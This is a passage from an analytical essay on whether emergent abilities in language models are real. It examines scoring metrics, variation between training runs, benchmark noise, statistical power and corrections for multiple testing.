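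The other 8% are cases that people labelled emergent under the remaining two metrics. Some readers have mistaken them for the share of jumps that survived the reanalysis, which would be about five of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks. A jump that appears under a different metric is not necessarily real, because that metric may also be nonlinear. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that ROUGE-L-Sum, a measure of text overlap and one of their examples of a metric with possible emergence, drops sharply when the per-token error rate rises only slightly. The 92% figure also does not show that those jumps would disappear. Testing that requires rescoring the models' outputs, which Schaeffer and colleagues could do only for LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-Bench had published.

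### LaMDA and the Brier score

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. For each item, this score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

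Du and colleagues dispute what this shows, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. Take a test with four options, each of which is right equally often. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 0 on a quarter of the items and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores

$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

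The second model's score is twice as good, but neither model can answer any of the questions. A Brier score that falls smoothly towards 0.75 may only mean that larger models are guessing with less confidence.

The rescored plots covered four tasks, with two, two, four and five answer options. Du and colleagues infer from the scale of the plots that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. Uninformed guessing would then score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model does better than that. If the inference is right, the Brier scores support the original description of these tasks, in which small models do no better than guessing and the largest one does. They would still not establish a jump, because one model doing better than guessing cannot show whether the improvement was sudden.

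### Jumps outside exact match

Wei and colleagues considered scoring rules in 2022, before Schaeffer and colleagues' paper. They accepted that exact-match scoring, which gives no partial credit, could disguise gradual improvement. But they called this "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also appear on classification tasks, where the model chooses from a list of options.

This is a good reply to the $p^L$ argument but not to the broader one. Under multiple choice grade, the mark on an item also jumps from 0 to 1, as soon as the right option overtakes the others. But if some items switch at 1 billion parameters, some at 5 billion and some at 50 billion, average accuracy rises gradually. It jumps only if many items switch at about the same model size. Schaeffer and colleagues get this result in their mathematical model by assuming that every item is equally difficult, which isn't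 true of real tests.

Wei and colleagues also plotted results on three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers, using every metric the suite provided. The jumps remained under all of them, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlap with the correct text. But partial credit can be nonlinear too. BLEU, for instance, rewards matching runs of up to four words, and a run matches only if every word in it is right. So these plots rule out exact match as the only cause, but the jumps could still come from how the answers were scored.

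Their most informative check used the loss on six tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped. On all six, the loss was already improving at model sizes where the usual scores were close to chance, as Schaeffer and colleagues would later argue. On the three tasks with written answers, however, the loss curve also bent where the scores jumped. On the three classification tasks, the probabilities of right and wrong options moved together as models grew, then separated at the size where accuracy jumped. Exact match and accuracy probably exaggerated these jumps, but the pace of learning seems to have changed as well.

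### Thresholds in training loss

Du and colleagues tested for such a change directly. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and tested copies of each saved throughout training on twelve benchmarks in English and Chinese. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, instead of model size. The three models followed nearly the same curve.

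Performance improved from the start on eight benchmarks. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam suite called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

A small test set cannot explain the flat part of the MMLU curve, because with 14,042 questions the standard error of a guessing model's score is only about 0.4 percentage points. Right-or-wrong marking does not seem to explain it either. When Du and colleagues scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the right answer, the turning point stayed at about the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the value for uninformed guessing. Du and colleagues marked GSM8K by exact match and did not report continuous scores for it, so the scoring rule could still explain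 the flat start there.

A threshold in loss would also produce a threshold in model size. If models train on the same amount of data, their loss follows

$$\text{loss}(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and $N_0$ and a are positive constants. The loss reaches a threshold η when

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/a}$$

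Smaller models would stay at chance and larger ones would rise above it, as in the 2022 definition.

In my view, this is the best evidence that some reported jumps involve more than scoring, but it has limits. Performance climbs gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, so Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a sudden leap. The evidence also comes mainly from three long training runs with one recipe, because none of the 28 smaller models they trained scored clearly above chance on the four benchmarks. Results from two public model families, Pythia and LLaMA, were inconclusive. The largest Pythia model still scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not released the copies saved during training. The 2.2 threshold also doesn't apply to other developers' models, since loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

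Berti and colleagues describe research that links emergence to competition inside the network between circuits that memorise examples and circuits that generalise. Changing the scoring rule also cannot explain why scores from separate training runs of the same recipe sometimes form two clusters, even when the scoring is continuous.

### Probability given to wrong answers

A later paper with the same lead author, *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), found that multiple-choice performance is hard to forecast even with continuous scores, so coarse scoring is not the only obstacle. The paper traced the calculation of multiple-choice scores step by step, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

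The calculation starts with the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model could have written. The second step converts this to an ordinary probability, and the third divides it by the total probability of all the answer options. The last step turns the result into a Brier score or a right-or-wrong mark.

Scores on individual test items tracked training compute less closely after they were converted from log-probabilities to accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of items had a correlation with compute above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Only about 40% did after the right answer was compared with the other options. Converting to a Brier score changed little, and converting to accuracy weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

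Most of the predictability therefore disappears before anyone marks an answer right or wrong, because of the probability that models give to the wrong options. A model that gives the right option 40% answers correctly if the other three options get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets 60%. Knowing how the probability of the right answer grows with scale is not enough to predict accuracy, because the probabilities of the wrong answers change too. The wrong-answer probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the right answer.

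The same mechanism can make steady learning look sudden. If the probability of the right option rises from 10% to 20% to 30% over three model sizes, while the strongest wrong option stays at 25%, only the largest model will answer correctly. If the strongest wrong option instead rises to 35%, the largest model will still be wrong, although it has learned just as much about the right answer.

These fluctuations don't simply cancel out over many items, because an item's mark depends on which option is ahead. A forecast of accuracy would require a separate trend for every option on every item, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues leave open whether such trends would extrapolate well. Their results weaken the 2023 paper's suggestion that a continuous score restores smooth, predictable progress. But they are not evidence that abilities appear suddenly, because a curve can be unpredictable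 due to noise, without any jump.

### Why stricter significance tests do not remove these jumps

Corrections for multiple testing guard against luck, but a scoring rule can create a jump without any luck. In the five-token example, exact match rises from 19% to 59% between 10 and 100 billion parameters. With 1,000 items, that difference is about 20 standard errors, with a p-value below 10⁻⁸⁰. Multiplying the p-value by 88,000, the largest correct count of BIG-Bench combinations, would make no practical difference. A new set of training runs with the same loss at each size would also show the same jump.

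Adding test items makes a jump of this kind more statistically significant, even though it also shows that the smallest model could already do the task occasionally. A test against a smooth curve may also miss the problem. A straight line through the first two exact-match scores predicts about 37% for the largest model, so its score of 59% looks like a clear jump. On the double-logarithm scale, the same three scores lie on a straight line, so there is no jump. The analyst has to choose between these scales on grounds other than a p-value.

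The rise in exact match is still real. The smallest model gets almost no sums right and the largest gets most of them right, and a sum with one wrong digit may be useless to someone who needs the correct answer. But the scoring rule makes the rise appear to come without warning. To check for this effect, researchers need the models' probabilities or full outputs, and enough test items to measure the accuracy of models that are nearly always wrong.

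## Variation between training runs

Even with full outputs and more test items, results still depend partly on random choices in the training run, mainly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training text. For some skills, these choices determine whether the model learns the skill at all.

Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of learning a task, whatever its size, and scores 80% if it learns the task and 10% if it doesn't. A laboratory that trains one small model and one large model has a one in four chance that only the large one learns the task. Accuracy would then appear to rise with size by 70 percentage points, about 44 standard errors on a 1,000-item test.

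Adding items would only make this result look stronger. The variance of a score from a single run has two parts:

$$\text{variance of a score} = \sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{n}$$

Here p is a trained model's true accuracy, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of p across runs, and n is the number of items. In the example, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 35 percentage points. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 lowers the standard deviation of a score from 35.2 points to 35.0. For a claim about the effect of model size, the sample size is the number of training runs.

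### One run at each size

Now suppose that the chance of a run learning the task rises gradually with model size, from 10% at the smallest of four sizes to 40%, 70% and 95% at the others. A laboratory trains one model at each size, and each model either learns the task or fails completely.

| Sizes at which the run succeeds | What the scaling curve shows | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Second, third and fourth | One jump, at the second size | 24% |
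| Third and fourth | One jump, at the third size | 36% |
| Fourth only | One jump, at the fourth size | 15% |
| All four | High from the start | 3% |
| None | Flat | 1% |
| Any other combination | At least one fall | 21% |

About 75% of these curves show one clean jump, which can come at any of three places. If two labs followed the same recipe and each saw one clean jump, they would disagree 63% of the time about where it came. With hundreds of runs at each size, the average would rise almost in a straight line.

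The models after the jump really can do the task. Random variation between training runs affects the model size at which the ability seems to appear, and it makes a gradual change in the odds of learning the task look like a threshold.

### Two clusters of runs

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found this pattern by training small models from hundreds of seeds. In its counting task, a model is given two numbers and must write out the sequence from one to the other. The researchers trained models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60, using 250 seeds at each model size. For addition, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. They varied model size by changing the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, which are the parts of the network that select which earlier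 tokens to draw information from.

At many sizes the results formed two separate clusters, one of runs that had learned a method that worked on longer inputs and one of runs that had not. A scaling curve made from one run per size jumps when one model falls in the low cluster and the next larger one falls in the high cluster. Researchers often use the same seed at every size, but this doesn't prevent such jumps, because the seed produces unrelated starting values for networks of different sizes.

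On the addition task, the most common accuracy across runs rose sharply at a particular model size. The average accuracy rose more evenly, and so did the share of runs that scored above 20%, except for a sudden change between two and three layers.

On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then recovered as networks became wider. Among runs that scored above 50%, accuracy rose throughout, so the average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Someone with only a few runs at each size might have concluded that larger models get worse at counting.

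These accuracies came from exact match, which can create jumps by itself, so the researchers rescored the runs with a continuous measure: the highest loss on any token in each answer, averaged over answers. The addition runs still formed two clusters. The counting runs did so less clearly, partly because only about 25% of them failed even at the size where the split was sharpest.

A third task, turning statements into questions, also produced two clusters. "The dog that can swim will bark" should become "Will the dog that can swim bark?", but a model that always moves the first auxiliary verb writes "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The question examples in the training data fitted both rules, while other sentences favoured one or the other. The researchers trained 80 models from scratch for each setting.

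When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. A developer who trained one model of each size could therefore see accuracy rise from about 70% to 100% or fall to 0%.

Averaging over seeds doesn't always remove a jump. When the share of training sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10%, average accuracy rose from near zero to about 80%. This jump came from changing the training data rather than model size, but it shows that the odds that a training run succeeds can change quickly.

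### Minimum capacity

The successful cluster appeared abruptly as models grew. Single-layer models trained to count never succeeded on longer sequences at any width, although they were almost perfect at the lengths used in training. On the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two heads per layer when they varied width. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* calls the size at which such runs first appear the minimum capacity for the task.

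These tasks have a threshold well below the size at which most runs succeed. A curve with one run per size will usually place that threshold too high. In the four-size example, a single run at the smallest size has a 90% chance of not learning the ability. Ten runs would have a 65% chance of including at least one success, and 29 runs would have a 95% chance. Training a small model many times can therefore give earlier warning of an ability than training it once and testing it on more items.

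### Partly retrained language models

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then continued training all the parameters on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. For each mixture, they used 80 different reinitialisations of the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

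With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored near 0%. With 10%, the runs split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, every run scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level with only 10% MMLU data.

They used Hartigan's dip test to check whether the split at 10% was real. The test measures the largest gap between the distribution of the data and the best-fitting single-peaked distribution. A gap too large to be explained by chance is evidence against a single cluster. The test gave p < 0.001 for the loss on MMLU answers, which is continuous. The loss on the training text formed one smooth peak across the same 80 runs, so the split was specific to the task.

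This is weaker evidence about large language models than the number of runs suggests. All 80 versions inherited their lower layers from a single training run, so the experiment leaves out most of the randomness of training from scratch. It also adds artificial variation, because a damaged model had to recover on a small amount of data. The paper's main text lists 80 seeds for the larger model too, while an appendix lists 20 per mixture. If one run in ten failed, 20 successes in a row would still happen 12% of the time.

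The clusters also differ from the jumps on Wei's list. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so a score near 0% means that the model isn't producing valid answers. The clusters mainly separated runs that had relearned the answer format from runs that had not. In the reported MMLU jumps, small models already score about 25% and larger ones score higher.

### When a run learns a skill

Repeated training runs from scratch exist for smaller language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five model sizes to the public Pythia family, bringing the total to ten per size. The models have between 14 million and 410 million parameters, and each run has 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

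In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten Pythia seeds at the same five sizes to find out when skills appear. One task gives the model a list of numbers followed by the same list without its last entry, which the model must supply. In other tasks, the model must complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

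Some of the smaller models never learned the copying task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. The training step at which models learned it varied widely between seeds, although larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints. Right-or-wrong scoring can't explain that rise, because the probability is continuous.

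The researchers then looked for the cause inside the network. They took the last checkpoint before a model solved a prompt and replaced the attention patterns in some of its heads with those from the next checkpoint. Replacing the patterns in 16 heads, with no other change to the model, recovered most of the improvement. The obstacle therefore seems to have been learning which parts of the text to attend to. But the researchers chose those 16 heads from more than a hundred candidates for having the largest effect on the same prompt, which probably exaggerates the result somewhat.

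A bigger limitation for claims about jumps is that the study defines emergence on a single prompt. The same model learned different copying prompts at different times. All ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model solved the original prompt, but only seven solved every prompt. In those seven, the sets of important heads overlapped about 4.7 times as much as expected by chance, so the prompts relied partly on the same heads, although in one run the overlap was only 1.4 times chance.

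Task accuracy averages over many prompts, so if a model learns them at different steps, its accuracy rises more gradually than its probability of answering any one prompt correctly. The study therefore shows that sudden, randomly timed learning happens, but not that accuracy on whole benchmark tasks jumps in this way. The study also notes that all the models have fewer than a billion parameters and that the skills are elementary.

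*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained six model sizes with three seeds each. The step at which models learned the harder tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but models always learned easy tasks early and hard ones late.

The timing within a run may even be predictable. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tracked attention heads that copy from earlier repetitions and a simpler kind of head that forms first. A formula fitted to five Pythia models used the simpler heads to predict when the copying heads would appear in six other models, with a median error of about 5%. Other definitions of when the heads appear gave errors of up to 13%. This could help a developer who is monitoring a run, but not someone who has only the final scores of smaller models.

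### Ordinary variation in benchmark scores

Most benchmark scores do not split into clusters. To measure how much they vary, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same text in the same order, changing only the initial weights (*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*). The table compares the standard deviation between runs with the standard error due to the limited number of test items, which is calculated from the paper's confidence intervals.

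| Benchmark | Items | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
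| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In Madaan and colleagues' data, the standard deviation between training runs is larger than the standard error from test items on five of 14 tests, including MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. An error bar based only on items is therefore too narrow, even when nothing unusual happens in training. Madaan and colleagues conclude that variation between runs is generally well below the 95% confidence interval for the items, but they compare one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors. In a fine-tuning project, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling variation.

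Differences between training runs are small compared with a typical reported jump. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that random variation can shift accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points in 1.3-billion-parameter models. A shift of that size could easily reverse a comparison between two training methods, but it could not raise accuracy on three-digit addition from 8% to 80%.

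Individual tasks vary more than averages do. BIG-Bench Hard combines 23 difficult BIG-Bench tasks. If their scores varied independently, a standard deviation of 0.87 points in the average would mean about 4 points for each task (0.87 × √23). The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Among 210 tasks with no true improvement, the largest rise would typically be about 16 points. This rough estimate suggests that ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the smaller jumps found by searching a whole suite.

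Similar average scores can hide differences between training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model from three seeds. The model's average score on standard tasks ranged only from 54.0 to 54.5, but on a grammar test, the method under study seemed to hurt performance with one seed and improve it with another.

The PolyPythias runs also had stable average scores. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among the 50 runs, both at 410 million parameters and with sudden spikes in training loss. Yet on two of the benchmarks, models trained from different seeds reached similar scores by getting partly different questions right. They agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

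This stability is only weak evidence against the clusters in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Clusters are most likely near a threshold, where some runs succeed and others fail. On four of the eight benchmarks, the Pythia models had not reached that point, since they scored no better than guessing at any size. On the other four, models of every size already did better than guessing. A test of average accuracy on these benchmarks therefore had little chance of finding clusters.

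A benchmark such as MMLU can look stable before models reach a threshold. Madaan and colleagues' ten 7-billion-parameter models all scored close to chance on MMLU after 210 billion tokens. The researchers also trained one 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its score jumped at about 800 billion tokens, on both accuracy and a continuous measure. They trained only one model of that size, so nobody knows whether another would have jumped at 600 billion tokens or at a trillion.

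The jump also depended on the question format. The usual MMLU test shows the options and asks for a letter. When scored by the probabilities they gave to the text of each answer instead, the 7-billion-parameter models got 37.5%. They could already pick out some correct answers by their text but could not yet do so by choosing a letter.

### Estimating noise from a single run

Training ten large models to measure noise is expensive. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) propose using the last few checkpoints of one run instead. A model's score moves up and down as training continues. On ARC Challenge, the score of a 1-billion-parameter model varied by 1.7 percentage points over its final 30 checkpoints.

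They tested the idea by training 20 such models, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with noisier scores across the final checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order. An R² of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

Heineman and colleagues found that noise estimates from 20 checkpoints were accurate to within 20% on 34 of 39 scores. But they compared each set of 20 with the 30 checkpoints they had drawn it from, so the overlap explains some of the agreement. If scores are independent and follow a bell curve, an estimate from 20 checkpoints falls within 20% of the true noise only about 78% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 50 checkpoints.

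They also found that benchmarks with more questions did not always have less checkpoint noise. A computer-generated benchmark with more than 30,000 questions had the most noise of those they compared, more than a 300-question sample of ARC Easy, a simpler science test.

This method gives a useful lower limit on the noise around a suspected jump. A rise no larger than the movement between neighbouring checkpoints is weak evidence of anything. But the method only measures how much a score varies within one cluster of runs, so it can't detect a second cluster or estimate how often a new run would land there. If a run has failed to learn a task, its last 20 checkpoints will probably all score near zero, and the estimated noise will be tiny. The estimate will probably also be tiny for a run that succeeded, because its last checkpoints will all score high.

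### How many runs are enough

Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size and 80% at the next. Fisher's exact test can compare the two success rates. It takes the total number of successes as fixed and calculates how often chance would divide them between the sizes at least this unevenly.

| Runs at each size | Chance of detecting the difference (two-sided p < 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 17% |
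| 10 | 64% |
| 12 | 81% |

With three runs at each size, the difference is not significant even if every run at one size outscores every run at the other. Twelve runs at each size are enough to reach the usual 80% power. PolyPythias has ten seeds, which is slightly too few.

Showing that the odds changed suddenly is harder because it requires more model sizes between the two, and smaller differences take more training runs to detect. A researcher would need 30 to 40 runs at each size to distinguish the 10% and 40% success rates in the four-size example.

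These numbers apply when runs either succeed or fail. If scores instead form one cluster with a standard deviation of a point or two, a 30-point rise is convincing with very few runs. But one run at each size can't show whether the scores cluster this way.

No jump on Wei's list comes close to meeting this requirement. The 92 entries credited to the largest model in a family come from only four training runs. If Chinchilla 70B did better than the smaller models in its family partly because it had learned to answer with letters, many of its 44 MMLU jumps could reflect that one change. Testing the same model on more topics would not add independent evidence.

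Repeated training runs are still rare in 2026. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most of its models, up to 3.1 billion parameters, and describes such replication as uncommon at this scale. *SPICE* (2026) used one seed per configuration and used its compute for tuning instead. *ReScraper* (2026) trained five seeds at its smallest model size, 400 million parameters, and describes measuring seed variance only at the smallest size as common practice. That practice could be misleading for emergent skills, because models too small to succeed in any run will show almost no variation between seeds.

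Training a large model repeatedly is very expensive but possible. Training a model like GPT-3 175B twelve times would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, roughly three times the training compute of OLMo 2 32B, an openly released model. Outsiders could not repeat the GPT-3 experiment exactly, because OpenAI has not released the training data, but they could run the same test on an open model family.

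## How to correct for hundreds of tests

Even if researchers had enough training runs and test items to calculate a trustworthy p-value for every task, they would still have to decide which of several hundred results to count as real jumps. Suppose they test 200 tasks, 20 of which really jump, at the usual threshold of 0.05 and with 80% power. They can expect to find 16 of the 20 jumps, along with 9 false positives from the other 180 tasks (180 × 0.05). So 9 of their 25 findings, or 36%, would be false.

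The threshold limits how many of the tasks without a jump pass the test, but the share of passing tasks that have no jump can still be high. Storey and Tibshirani (2003) warn in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies* that people often confuse these two rates. Passing results close to the threshold are the least reliable. If the test results follow a bell curve and all 20 jumps are equally large, a task with a p-value just under 0.05 has about a 77% chance of being a false positive.

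### Two error rates

The older corrections limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. In the example, if the tests are independent, this probability without correction is $1 - 0.95^{180}$, or about 99.99%.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false findings instead. If R tasks pass and V of them are false positives, then

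$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{R}\right]$$

with V/R set to 0 when nothing passes. If no task in the family really jumps, every finding is false, and the two error rates are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate is never higher than the family-wise rate and is often much lower. A procedure that keeps the family-wise rate below 5% therefore keeps the false discovery rate below 5% too.

The right correction depends on how much damage one false positive does. In Benjamini and Hochberg's example, researchers test several new treatments and recommend one, so a single false positive could be the treatment doctors adopt. But if doctors compare two treatments on fifteen outcomes, one false positive need not change the overall conclusion. Similarly, the claim that three-digit addition jumps in GPT-3 depends on a single finding, while the claim that dozens of BIG-Bench tasks jump can still hold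 if a few of the findings are wrong.

### Four procedures on ten p-values

The table shows four corrections applied to the same ten p-values, ranked from smallest to largest. Seven of the p-values are below 0.05. The other columns show each correction's threshold at each rank.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
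| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
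| **Number that pass** | 7 uncorrected | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The **Bonferroni** correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 10 tests each one uses a threshold of 0.005. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

The **Holm** procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on until one is above its threshold. Here the third p-value, 0.012, is above 0.05/8, so the procedure stops with two findings. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, proved that this still limits the family-wise error rate to 5%. If k of the ten tasks have no jump, then with at least 95% probability all k of their p-values are above 0.05/k. In that case, the procedure stops at the first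 of these tasks it reaches, because at most 10 − k others have passed and the threshold is therefore no higher than 0.05/k.

Holm's procedure needs no more assumptions than Bonferroni's and always detects at least as many effects. In Holm's example of ten tests, four have very large effects, two have moderate effects and four have none. Bonferroni's procedure detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's does so 57% of the time. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's procedure "uniformly better" and suggest that researchers neglect it because of how statisticians had presented it.

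**Benjamini-Hochberg** limits the false discovery rate. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then starts with the largest and compares each with a threshold of its rank × 0.05/10. When a p-value is at or below its threshold, that task and all those with smaller p-values pass. Here the five largest p-values fail, but the next, 0.024, is below its threshold of 0.025, so five tasks pass.

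Applying a threshold of t to m tests produces at most mt false positives on average. If k tasks pass, the share of them that are false positives is roughly mt/k or less. With ten tests and a threshold of 0.024, five tasks pass and this estimate is 10 × 0.024/5 = 4.8%. With a threshold of 0.049, seven pass and it is 7%. The procedure picks the highest threshold that keeps the estimate within 5%. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, for independent tests, this keeps the average share of false positives within 5%.

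**Benjamini-Yekutieli** works under any dependence between the tests. It divides the 5% by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, about 2.93, and then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg steps at 1.7%. Only one task passes. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proves that the adjustment is always sufficient, but also describes it as "very often unneeded".

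This procedure yields fewer findings than Bonferroni here, even though it controls a less strict error rate. Its threshold is higher than Bonferroni's only at ranks above the sum in the divisor, which is about 5.9 for 210 tasks. The procedure is therefore worth using only if researchers expect at least six findings. They have to choose it beforehand, because running several procedures and reporting the most generous one would be another uncorrected search.

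All four procedures take the p-values as given, so tasks that pass a corrected test against chance still need not be jumps.

### How much power the corrections cost

In the 200-task example, Bonferroni would find only about 3 of the 20 real jumps, and Benjamini-Hochberg 6 or 7. Without a correction, the researchers would find 16. Benjamini and Hochberg found a similar gap in simulations of 32 tests, each with a real effect, where Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and their procedure detected 65%.

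Correcting for many tests makes above-chance accuracy hardest to detect on small test sets. On a task with 32 four-choice items, a Bonferroni correction for 210 tasks raises the number of right answers needed from 13 to 18. A model with a true accuracy of 40% would then reach the threshold less than 5% of the time, instead of about 54%.

Correcting for hundreds of tests removes few large jumps on long tests. A jump whose true size is five standard errors would pass a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests about 94% of the time.

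### Estimating how many tasks really jump

P-values from tasks without a jump spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those from real jumps cluster near 0. Nearly all p-values above 0.5 should therefore come from tasks without a jump, and about as many tasks without a jump should have p-values below 0.5. Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, used this to estimate the share of null hypotheses that are true:

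$$\hat{\pi}_0 = \frac{\text{number of p-values above } \lambda}{(1-\lambda)\,m}$$

Here m is the number of tests and λ is a cutoff such as 0.5. In the 200-task example, about 90 p-values would be above 0.5, so the estimated share of tasks with no jump is 90/100, or 90%, which is correct. Researchers can then run Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%/0.9, or about 5.6%, and still expect at most 5% of their findings to be false. The gain is small because most tasks in the example have no jump.

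The estimate can also show how many effects are real without identifying them, which is more relevant to reported jumps. Storey and Tibshirani applied it to 3,170 genes measured in two types of breast tumour. They estimated that at least 33% of the genes, or more than 1,000, differed in activity between the two types. Yet they could identify only 160 genes at a false discovery rate of 5%, and the original Benjamini-Hochberg procedure found 88.

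A benchmark suite has far fewer tasks than a genome has genes, so the estimated share of tasks with jumps is less precise. With 200 independent tasks, its standard error is about 7 percentage points, or 13 tasks. An estimate of 20 jumps would therefore be hard to distinguish from zero.

The method is unreliable with only ten tests. Only one p-value in the table is above 0.5, so the estimated share of true null hypotheses is 20%. Benjamini-Hochberg would then run at a 25% level, and eight tasks would pass, including the one with a p-value of 0.20.

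Short tests cause the opposite problem because their p-values can't spread evenly. If a model guesses on 32 four-choice items, its p-value against chance is above 0.5 about 59% of the time. For a suite of such tasks, the formula would estimate that 119% have no real effect. This overestimate makes the correction more cautious, but it could hide many real jumps.

### Which tests to count

Every correction depends on the size of the family of tests, which researchers have to choose. The table shows what Bonferroni requires for several possible families in BIG-Bench, using one-sided tests.

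| Family of tests | Number | p-value needed | Rise needed, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task named in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 220 tasks, one metric, one model family | 220 | 0.00023 | 3.5 |
| 220 tasks, three metrics, one model family | 660 | 0.000076 | 3.8 |
| 220 tasks, three metrics, ten model families | 6,600 | 0.0000076 | 4.3 |
| All 88,000 combinations of task, metric and model family | 88,000 | 0.00000057 | 4.9 |

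The choice matters less than it seems from the second column. Going from 220 tests to 88,000 increases the required rise only from 3.5 to 4.9 standard errors, and doubling the number of items per task would more than offset this. Naming the task in advance helps much more.

The set of tests to correct for should match the claim. Someone who picked one task, one metric and one model family before seeing any results has made one test. Wei's list of 137 includes a task if it jumped in any one model family, so the count should include every pair of task and model family. If the list's compilers also chose among metrics after seeing the curves, the count should include those metrics too.

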